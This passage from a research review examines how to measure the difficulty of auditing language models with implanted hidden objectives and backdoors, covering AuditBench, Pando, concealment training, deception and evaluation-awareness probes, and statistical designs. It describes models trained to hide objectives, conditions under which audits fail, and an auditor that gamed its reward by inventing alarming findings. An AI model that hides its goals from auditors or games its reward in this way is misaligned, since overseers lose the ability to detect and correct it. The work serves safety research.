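| Detections when the auditor knows the politician (level 4) | 7 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
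| Detections when the auditor knows everything (level 5) | 7 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 25 of 150 |

The larger models did not learn a narrower trigger than the smallest, but the smallest was already so selective that they had little room to improve. Detection showed no clear trend with model size at levels 1 to 4.

At level 5, detections rise with model size. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model produced none, so the rise probably isn't just because larger models are more willing to play along. However, the 150 responses came from only 50 prompts, which weakens the evidence. If responses to the same prompt always agreed, the difference between the smallest and largest models would be borderline significant. Petri's level 5 audits also showed no rise, with the behavior appearing in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 audits.

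The samples are too small to rule out a moderate trend. Suppose a technique's true success rate is 10% on the smallest model and 20% on the largest. With 30 responses from each, a standard significance test would detect this difference less than one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 responses from each model.

Pooling the five techniques reduces the uncertainty only a little. At level 4, the 95% confidence interval for the largest model's detection rate runs from about 4 points below the smallest model's to 6 points above it. Since detection rates are around 5%, the largest model could be much harder to audit than the smallest, or its objectives could be detected more than twice as often.

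The techniques failed on every model at levels 1 to 3, so even a large effect of model size could go undetected there. Measuring that effect requires audits that sometimes succeed.

### When the model family changes too

AuditBench covers a wider range of model sizes but doesn't show whether detection difficulty differs between them. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted their behaviors in both Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the same methods and datasets. They report that the Qwen versions also show their behaviors and rarely confess, but they give the auditing agent's success rates only for Llama.

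Even with those rates, a difference would be hard to interpret. Qwen and Llama had different developers and pretraining data, and either could affect an audit. About half of the Qwen versions failed the stricter check by Kane and colleagues, so the implanted behavior may also have been weaker in some of them.

Differences between model families can easily hide an effect of size. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt, to see whether the model drifts into its backdoor behavior. Across six models, each from a different family, detection had no clear relationship with size. Of the two smallest models, both with three billion parameters, Granite showed its backdoor behavior four times and Llama once. The backdoors in the two largest models were among the hardest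 to detect, but with only one model per family, that could be a coincidence.

### Traces in text, weights and activations

*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger models are better at concealment. The researchers instructed models to hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, or trained them to do so with methods such as DPO. They then trained a classifier to distinguish short stories written by these models from those written by the original, honest models.

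Across six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier reliably detected the DPO-trained models, but concealment by instruction was harder to detect in larger models. On Llama 70B and three GPT models, the classifier did no better than chance, even after training on stories from the model it was testing, and larger classifiers did no better.

This result may not carry over to implanted objectives, which come from training. The trained concealers were easy to spot at least partly because training had made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. A large model that is only given an instruction about athletes can probably still write an ordinary story, so a classifier may have had little to find.

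Evidence from weights is mixed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a backdoor stood out about twice as much in the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as in the 270-million-parameter version. But one detection rule that the researchers had tuned on the smaller model wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean updates to the larger one.

By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that its weight-based detector worked at 1.5 billion parameters but failed at seven billion. At the larger size, the random starting values of training affected the weights more than the amount of poisoned data did. A behavioral detector still worked at that size with the same thresholds.

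Activations may become more informative in larger models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes worked better on larger models. But a probe also has to read the right layer, which can change with model size.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from real use. A model that recognizes an audit as a test could hide its objective. In Qwen 2.5, the signal was clearest in the last few layers at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but in the first few at 14 and 32 billion. An internal tool that reads a fixed relative depth could therefore work on one model size and fail on another, even if both models contain the information.

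*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argued that larger models are better at recognizing tests, based on 15 models but few sizes from most families. Manek tested more sizes per family and did not find this pattern. In Gemma 2, the probe's best score (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.76 at two billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it fell from 0.79 at three billion to 0.69 at seven billion, then rose to 0.75 at 14 billion.

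### Whether larger models describe themselves better

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of size, because their models learned the same behavior about equally well. They trained Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character's secret preferences, *p*, were weights on five product attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights.

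The researchers worked out from each model's choices which weights it was using, *p̂*, and separately asked it to state them, *p̃*. They then calculated two correlations:

quality of choices = corr(*p̂*, *p*)

accuracy of self-report = corr(*p̂*, *p̃*)

Models of every size reached about 0.9 for the quality of their choices, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain its earlier accuracy in self-reports. That accuracy had been moderate before training, when common sense guided both its choices and its reports. In a separate run at that size, self-report accuracy rose from about 0.25 to 0.83 between two points in training, while the quality of choices rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. An auditor relying on self-reports would have learned far more from the later version, although the two behaved similarly.

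Besides size, the choice of layers to train affected accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers didn't train the models to conceal anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model with an objective to hide would be easier to question.

Larger models also gain more from training in self-report. With the introspection adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained, Qwen 3 models correctly described their implanted behaviors 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size. The audited model is also the auditing tool here, so a larger one might do better because it knows more about its own behavior or because it is better at learning to report.

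### A better auditor of the same size

An auditor can improve without getting larger. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used in AuditBench's agent, to investigate models with a hidden behavior written into their system prompts.

The researchers' first two reward schemes failed. One rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and the other for a correct answer. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model worked better. They also found that the training had to include models with nothing planted, or false alarms would rise.

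The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. It matched Opus on an overall score that also counts how realistic the auditor's scenarios are. It had learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the answers, instead of pressing for a confession. The improvement carried over to AuditBench models, whose behaviors are in their weights.

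If the ordinary Haiku auditor fails to detect a model organism's implanted objective, the trained Haiku auditor may find it only moderately hard to detect, so a study of how the audited model's size affects difficulty has to use the same auditor throughout.

### An experiment on size alone

A team could settle much of this by implanting the same objectives in one model family at several sizes, such as Qwen 3 at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

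The team would have to match expression rates across model sizes, because the same training can affect larger models more. When *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested backdoors in Qwen2.5-Coder, the average expression rate rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. The six-point tolerance that Szablewski and colleagues used would be a reasonable target.

But matching expression rates may require giving the larger models less training, which could leave fainter traces for internal methods to detect. The team should build a second set in which every size gets the same training. If size has the same effect in both sets, neither the amount of training nor the expression rate is likely to explain it.

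Each size also needs its own controls, since the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's models often looked loyal even without the training.

The same version of one auditor should then audit every model with the same instructions, tools and budget. For methods that use model internals, the team should choose the layer and threshold again at each size, using the same procedure on separate models. Repeating the audits with a stronger auditor would show whether any effect of size depends on the auditor.

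The number of objectives matters more than the number of audits. Suppose the true difference in detection rate between the largest and smallest models varies from one objective to another with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 16 audits per model and detection rates near 50%, chance adds another 18 points, for a combined standard deviation of √(25² + 18²), or about 31. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

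(2.8 × 31 / 20)² ≈ 19 objectives

With AuditBench's 14 objectives, the average difference would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detecting it.

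## Separating the effects of several dimensions

Builders who change one dimension at a time learn its effect only while the others stay at their starting values, and that effect may differ when the others change. For instance, an internal tool might help auditors only when the model has had little concealment training.

Suppose a team gets these detection rates:

| | Weak concealment | Strong concealment |
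|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 40% | 30% |
| Chat and an internal tool | 60% | 30% |

A team that changes one thing at a time starts with chat alone and weak concealment, where auditors succeed 40% of the time. Adding the tool raises the success rate by 20 points. Strengthening the concealment instead, without the tool, lowers it by 10 points. If the two effects added up, auditors with the tool would succeed against strong concealment 40 + 20 − 10 = 50% of the time. The true rate is 30%, but the team never tested that combination.

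In a crossed design, the team tests every combination. The main effect of the tool is its average effect over both levels of concealment, (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points, which doesn't match its effect at either level. The interaction is the difference between its effects at the two levels, 0 − 20 = −20 points.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many audits. With *n* independent audits in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of σ per audit, the standard error is σ/√*n* for a main effect and 2σ/√*n* for the interaction. With 100 audits per cell and detection rates near 50%, these standard errors are 5 and 10 percentage points.

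The number of combinations also grows quickly. Seven dimensions with two levels each make 128 combinations for every objective, so most teams will cross only a few. Some omitted combinations matter more than others. Szablewski and colleagues used only DPO when they put the quirk into an earlier stage of training, so we can't tell from their results whether earlier training would also make a quirk learned from transcripts harder to detect.

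### Pando: 720 models with known rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest crossed design so far. Each model uses a hidden rule to make one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's price, color and condition.

The rule is a decision tree, and its depth is the number of fields it uses, from one to four. A rule of depth one might be to buy any used car. At depth four, the tree has 15 branching points, many of which can have their own thresholds.

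The researchers combined each depth with three kinds of training on explanations. Some models learned to add a short, faithful reason that names the fields they use. Others learned to give a reason from a second rule of the same depth that shares no fields with the real one. A third group learned only the decisions. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of depth, explanation and setting, for a total of 20 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 models, each with a newly generated tree.

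All the models started as the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and each was trained on 100,000 examples. The researchers replaced any model that followed its rule less than 95% of the time on new inputs, so deep rules can't look harder to audit just because the models learned them badly.

Each auditor sees ten random inputs with the model's decisions and has to predict the model's decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule. One auditor gets only the examples, and each of the others also gets the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. Prefilling starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". The gradient method measures how strongly small changes in the model's representation of each field affect the decision. Relevance patching (RelP) refines this method.

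The table gives the share of correct predictions for models with no training in explanation. Random guessing would get about half right.

| Added to the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Prefilling | 97.0% | 87.1% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| Gradient | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% |
| RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
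| Logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% |

Depth makes far more difference than any tool. RelP's lead over the examples alone is 2.2 points at depth 1, about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 at depth 4. The lead is small at depth 1 because the examples alone leave little room for improvement. It shrinks again at depth 4 because auditors can't work out so many thresholds from ten examples, even if they know which fields matter.

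Zhong and colleagues also used F1 to score whether the inferred rule named the right fields. By this measure, RelP's lead grows from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4. Between depths 3 and 4, its lead in predictions nearly halves while its lead in naming fields hardly changes. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether a tool seems to lose its value on harder models.

The next table averages over depth and compares the three kinds of explanation.

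| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Prefilling adds 8.8 points when explanations are faithful and subtracts 1.9 when they are false, an interaction of 10.7 points. Even if the four figures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Auditors with prefilling also named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

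When explanations are absent or false, the two gradient methods beat the examples alone by roughly three to five points. No other internal method, including one that traces circuits of features through the model, beats the examples alone by more than about half a point with any kind of explanation.

The researchers analyzed what made each tool's scores for the fields in the car models vary. For RelP, 56% of the variation came from whether the field was part of the rule. For the logit lens, 47% came from which field it was, and being part of the rule added only 2%. Sparse autoencoder features had a similar problem, since a feature for BMW cars activates when the input mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

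A better tool might still exist, but it isn't easy to find. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the auditor, and the final auditor beat RelP by only one or two points.

Pando is simpler than an audit because the auditor knows the ten fields and that a rule exists, and it can't choose its own inputs. The auditor's accuracy is also not a detection rate, since an auditor can predict most decisions from a partly wrong rule. The advantage of the simple setup is that little differs between the cells apart from the dimensions being varied.

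### A limit on what internal access can add

Prefilling does so well with faithful explanations because the model tells the auditor what it is doing. If auditors can get the answer by asking, an internal tool can add little, and any apparent gain from it may only mean that the comparison auditor asked badly. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and prove a limit on the real gain.

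Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the internal tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. Let Acc*(*D*, *V*) be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows *D*, *V* and *X*, and let Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) be the same with *W* added. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The last term is conditional mutual information, the amount by which *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows the rest.

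The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore *W*. For the right side, let *η* be the probability of a "yes" given everything the predictor knows. The best predictor picks the more likely answer and is right with probability ½ + |*η* − ½|. Learning *W* moves *η*, and the average accuracy can't rise by more than the average distance *η* moves. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in each case to the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without *W*. Averaged over all cases, this divergence is the mutual information.

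For the best predictor to gain five percentage points, *W* has to supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information. Complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no decision is about 0.69 nats, so a small fraction of that could be enough. But if the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *W* can't improve the prediction.

Because real auditors are not the best possible predictors, a tool that adds no information can still help them by more clearly presenting the information they already have. The limit therefore doesn't apply directly to an agent like the one in AuditBench. Zhong and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't control what its models reveal when asked or how many questions the auditor asks. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of new information from the effect of better questioning.

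### When concealment reverses a tool's effect

AuditBench also crosses two ways of implanting the behavior with two kinds of concealment training. The five internal tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested raised the average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, but made the auditing agent perform worse when the concealment training used KTO.

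| Internal tools compared with chat alone | Supervised concealment | KTO | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-trained | +6.7 points | −3.5 points | −10.2 points |
| Transcript-trained | Within one point | −3.8 points | About −3 to −5 points |

The tools' average effect across the four cells is within half a point of zero. If a benchmark published only this average, readers could conclude that internal tools make no difference, when they help on one kind of model and do harm on two others.

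The interaction estimate of −10.2 points is imprecise. If every detection rate were near 50%, random variation between runs would give it a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin is smaller if the agent nearly always succeeds on some models and nearly always fails on others. But the interaction may also vary across behaviors, and if the standard deviation of that variation is 25 points, the margin for new behaviors could be as wide as 18 points.

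The way the researchers tuned their tools could also have produced part of the interaction. They chose settings such as steering strength using 12 models that all had supervised concealment, so the tools may have been a poor fit for KTO models, while chat alone had no such settings to tune. Tuning on some models of each kind, and then testing on other behaviors, would remove this problem.

A later result suggests that the tools do matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave the agent a different honesty-steering tool, which used a new steering method and new examples for finding the honest direction. On document-trained models, the agent found the behavior in 83% to 91% of runs across both kinds of concealment, compared with 35% to 39% with AuditBench's original honesty steering and 42% to 44% with no steering. KTO evidently doesn't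 make every internal tool ineffective, at least on document-trained models.

An average over internal methods also depends on which methods it includes. AuditBench's five internal methods average about 35% across all the models. Adding the introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, which reached 59% on an earlier version of the suite, would raise the average to about 39%.

Which models are hardest to audit can also depend on the method. AuditBench's agent does worst on transcript-trained KTO models. Boëlle and colleagues tested introspection adapters on the Qwen versions and reported how much weight averaging improved each group, in points and as a percentage. These figures imply that with the adapter but without averaging, document-trained models described their behavior about 19% of the time under supervised concealment and 8% under KTO, while transcript-trained models did so about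 18% and 17% of the time. By this method, the document-trained KTO models are clearly the hardest. The comparison is loose because Qwen is a different, smaller model and the adapter answers single questions without an investigating agent.

### Comparing dimensions in one regression

With more than two or three dimensions, tables of cells become unwieldy. A logistic regression can estimate all the effects together. Let *p* be the probability that an audit succeeds, *T* equal 1 if the auditor has the internal tool and 0 otherwise, and *K* equal 1 for strong concealment and 0 for weak. Then

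ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT* + *cK* + *dTK* + *u* + *v*

Here *u* adjusts for the objective and *v* for the individual model, since repeated audits of the same objective or model tend to agree. If *u* and *v* are zero, the invented rates at the start of this section give *a* = −0.41, *b* = 0.81, *c* = −0.44 and *d* = −0.81. The interaction *d* cancels *b*, so the tool does not help when concealment is strong.

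Each further dimension adds one term for its own effect and one for its product with *T*. A study of behavioral, internal and data-based methods needs a separate product term for each family it compares with the baseline. It should also allow for differences between tools in the same family, because otherwise one bad tool can make the whole family look useless.

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of success, so an interaction measured in percentage points may disappear on this scale. A tool that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a detection rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%. In percentage points, the tool seems to help less on the easier model, although its effect in the regression is the same for both. A reversal from helping to hurting, as in AuditBench, would normally show up on either scale.

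The regression should include expression rate as a predictor, because the implanted behaviors differ in strength, as the screening by Kane and colleagues showed. But including it changes what the other terms mean. KTO models in AuditBench show their behavior more often in everyday replies, which helps auditors. With expression rate held fixed, the concealment term would leave out this effect. Researchers who want the total effect of concealment training should also fit the regression without expression rate.

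### Testing the regression on new objectives

A regression with many terms can fit past audits well and still predict new ones badly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight regressions for the performance of AI agents by how well each predicts observations left out of the fit. This check usually leaves out one observation at a time. That would be too easy a test for audits, because the regression would still be fitted to other audits of the same objective and could use them to estimate how hard that objective is to detect.

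A better test is to leave out all models with a given objective, fit the regression to the rest, and predict the audit results for the omitted models. The researchers repeat this for each objective, then compare the errors with those of two simpler regressions, one without interactions and one that always predicts the average rate for the method. If the interactions don't improve the predictions, there is little reason to expect them to hold for a new objective.

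AuditBench has only 14 behaviors, which limits what such a regression can estimate. Implanting method, concealment and tool vary within each behavior, so each effect can be estimated from 14 matched comparisons. Behavioral footprint and trigger vary only between behaviors, so there are only 14 data points for estimating their effects, however many audits the researchers run. With 14 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. If a team tested five irrelevant properties of the behaviors and the tests were independent, it would have a 23% chance of finding at least one that seemed to matter.

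Partial pooling helps a little by pulling the estimate for each objective toward the overall average, most strongly where there is little data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used it for a trial with only five laboratory tasks and added mild prior assumptions to keep the estimates within a reasonable range. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it can't make up for the lack of variety among the 14 behaviors.

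Suppose the interaction between a tool and concealment varies across objectives with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 16 audits in each cell and success rates near 50%, chance variation has a standard deviation of another 25 points, and the two combine to about 35. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of 10 points, researchers would need about (2.8 × 35/10)² ≈ 96 objectives. Even with unlimited audits of each model, they would need 49. Pando reached 720 rules because a program can generate decision trees, but objectives like those in AuditBench take more work to build.

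## Placing auditing methods and models on one difficulty scale

Suppose one auditing method finds the hidden objective in 60% of audits and another finds it in 40%. If they audited different model organisms, the first method may be better, or the models it audited may have been easier. Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with it by placing test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In audits, the methods are the test-takers and the model organisms are the questions.

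### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each method an ability *θ* and each organism a difficulty *b*. The probability that an audit succeeds is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

The odds of success depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. This difference is measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| *θ* − *b* | Chance of success |
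|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so researchers estimate both from the same results. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes one method, which starts with rough estimates of ability, such as each test-taker's number of successes, and finds the difficulties that best fit the results. It then holds those difficulties fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

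Not every method has to audit every organism, but some overlap is necessary. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, gave two groups of people different versions of a number-series test and linked the versions with ten shared questions. AuditBench and the sandbagging game have no such link. To put their models on one scale, someone would have to run the same methods, with the same agent and budget, on both sets of models.

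The zero point is arbitrary, so researchers also have to choose one. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of AI capability based on item response theory. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An auditing scale could set the ability of AuditBench's chat-only agent to 0, and other studies could then include that agent as a reference.

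### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, a given improvement in ability raises the log-odds of success equally on every organism. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each organism a discrimination *a*:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If *a* = 2, a method one logit below an organism's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, and a method one logit above it succeeds 88% of the time. If *a* = 0.5, the rates are 38% and 62%, so results on that organism are only weak evidence about which method is better.

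Discrimination could be low if success depends partly on things other than auditing skill. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks Llama already had. An agent that investigated well might still find one of those quirks and fail the run.

Discrimination can be negative, meaning that better test-takers do worse on the problem. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treat this as a sign that the problem was badly chosen. It could happen in an audit if only the strongest methods draw out a convincing false confession. An organism that never shows its objective is also a faulty question, but it would just get a very high difficulty rating, so builders should screen for such organisms first, as Kane and colleagues did.

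A third parameter, *c*, is the success rate of a test-taker with almost no ability:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

AuditBench allows ten guesses, so *c*, the chance of succeeding by guessing alone, is above zero. With 100 equally plausible quirks, *c* would be 0.1, and a method whose ability equals the difficulty would succeed 55% of the time instead of 50%. The real value must differ between organisms, because an agent that has learned nothing is more likely to guess flattery than coded messages in synthetic data.

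The Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing, so it can predict scores below chance. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used it for a test in which 197 students were asked 225 times to pick the odd one out of three photographs of faces. A random guess is right a third of the time, but for one of the harder questions the model gives the average student a 30% chance of success.

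The guessing rate *c* is not a guaranteed minimum, though. The researchers had chosen photographs that a face-recognition program tends to confuse, and the program got only 14% right. Similarly, an auditing agent that follows up false confessions could do worse than one that lists the ten most common quirks without investigating.

### What the AuditBench averages imply

AuditBench's average detection rate is 51.3% on its easiest training combination (documents with supervised concealment) and 22.2% on its hardest (transcripts with KTO). Converting both to log-odds gives a rough difference in difficulty:

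ln(0.513/0.487) − ln(0.222/0.778) = 0.05 − (−1.25) ≈ 1.3 logits

By this estimate, a method that succeeds half the time on the hardest combination would succeed 79% of the time on the easiest.

The estimate is approximate because the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds. When a tool almost always or almost never succeeds on a model, making the model one logit harder barely changes the success rate, so an average that includes many such cases understates the difference in difficulty. For example, if half of the tool-model pairings in each training combination were two logits easier than that combination's midpoint and half were two logits harder, the two midpoints would have to be 2.4 logits apart to produce averages of 51.3% and 22.2%.

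Guessing matters too. If 10% of audits would succeed by luck alone, the first calculation gives 1.7 logits instead of 1.3.

Fitting an item response model to the individual results would avoid averaging over such different cases. Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the agent succeeded with each of the 13 sets of tools on each of the 56 models, so the data for this are available. No published study appears to have fitted such a model with auditing methods as the test-takers.

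### Rating examiners and cases together

Fingerprint examination is a close precedent. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decides whether they match. Some pairs are much harder than others, so an examiner's error rate depends on which pairs they get.

Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted the Rasch model to an FBI study in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. Examiners who got between 94% and 96% right differed substantially in estimated ability, because some had seen harder pairs than others.

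Fingerprint pairs that are too easy can't separate examiners by ability. *Proficiency testing of fingerprint examiners with Bayesian Item Response Theory* (Luby and Kadane, 2018) analyzes a routine proficiency test that 431 analysts took. Most participants in tests of this kind get everything right. In the Rasch model, the information one result gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of success. This is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and 0.0475 when *P* is 5% or 95%. Researchers comparing two auditing methods therefore need about five times as many runs on organisms that the methods almost always or almost never catch as on organisms they catch half the time.

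Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, which they did in 4,907 of 17,121 responses. Luby and colleagues left these out of their main analysis and noted that counting them as errors generally makes more pairs look difficult. If auditors were allowed to report nothing, whoever scored the audit would also have to decide whether to leave those responses out or count them as errors.

Luby and colleagues model the decision in steps. The examiner first decides whether the crime-scene print is usable, then whether there is enough to compare, then which way the evidence points and whether it is conclusive. They give each examiner and each pair of prints a separate number for each step. Some of the examiners' numbers measure a tendency, such as readiness to commit to an answer, rather than a skill.

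An audit could be scored in similar steps: whether the auditor reports an objective at all, whether it gets the topic right, and whether it gets the trigger right. The first step could include benign models. An auditor that reports an objective in every model would then get a high score for readiness to raise an alarm, separate from its score for skill at finding objectives.

### Using AI systems as test-takers

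AI researchers already use item response theory, but usually to rate models by their answers to benchmark questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models took different benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model to AI agents' results and obtains a ranking similar to Epoch's.

For each model and benchmark, *Messier* keeps only the results from the scaffold that worked best. Auditing researchers would have to make a similar choice. Prefilling and scaffolded prefilling use the same technique but had detection rates 17 points apart in AuditBench. If they count as one test-taker, its ability depends on which version the researchers keep.

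The closest work to an auditing scale is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They collected answers from up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. The models are the test-takers, and the prompts are the questions.

Even with that many test-takers, the researchers had trouble estimating discrimination. If a question happens to divide the models perfectly into strong and weak, the best-fitting *a* is infinite. The researchers split the models in half and picked the 25 questions from one benchmark that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions, which pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values, raised this to 68%.

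AuditBench evaluates only 13 auditing configurations, all using the same agent with different tools. That is too few to estimate a separate discrimination parameter for each of its 56 models without strong prior assumptions. It would be safer to start by estimating one shared value for each training combination. Running the same tools with several agents would add configurations without requiring new model organisms.

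### Explaining why a model is difficult

A difficulty estimate says how hard an organism is to audit, but not why. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, builds each difficulty from known properties of the question. With a later addition, the residual *ε*, it is

*b* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *ε*

Each *q* is a property of the organism, such as how rare its trigger is, and each weight *w* is the number of logits that one unit of the property adds to its difficulty. The residual is the difficulty that the listed properties don't explain.

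The weights below are invented to show the calculation for an organism trained on documents, with a narrow footprint and a trigger in one of every 1,000 prompts.

| Property | Value | Weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting difficulty | | | −1.0 |
| Trigger rarity (factors of ten beyond 1 in 10) | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Narrow footprint | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| KTO instead of supervised concealment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
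| Transcripts instead of documents | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Predicted difficulty** | | | **1.5** |

A method with ability 0.5 should succeed in 27% of audits of this organism. If the organism's estimated difficulty turns out to be 0.5 instead, the method should succeed half the time, and the residual is −1. Something not in the table made the organism easier to audit, perhaps an unusual writing style in its training data.

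The invented weights for KTO and transcripts add up to 1.3 logits, roughly the gap between AuditBench's easiest and hardest combinations. Any other pair with the same sum would fit that gap equally well, so estimating each weight separately requires results from the other two combinations.

Fischer's original model has no residual, so it assumes that the listed properties explain difficulty completely, which they almost never do. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, the properties accounted for about 88% of the variance in difficulty, yet a standard test of fit rejected the model. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that the properties are unimportant.

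Leaving out the residual can also make a property look more important than it is. Loe and colleagues predicted the difficulty of their number-series questions from five mental operations, such as noticing that a series is really two interleaved ones. All five operations had statistically significant weights in the model without a residual, but only four did in the model with one. Without a residual, thousands of answers to 49 questions count as evidence about thousands of different questions. AuditBench has 11,648 runs but only 14 behaviors, so a study of it would face the same risk.

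The five operations explained 69% of the variance in difficulty, which would still leave a lot of uncertainty about a new model organism. If difficulties had a standard deviation of 2 logits, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.31, or about 1.1 logits. For an organism with a predicted detection rate of 50%, the 95% range for the actual rate would then be about 10% to 90%, even if the researchers knew the weights exactly.

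The properties also need numerical ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces 18 rubrics that rate how much a question demands of some ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied them to 16,108 benchmark questions. Predictors that used these ratings did better than predictors trained directly on the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Builders could write similar rubrics for trigger complexity or footprint and rate every organism before any audit, so that the audit results can't influence the ratings.

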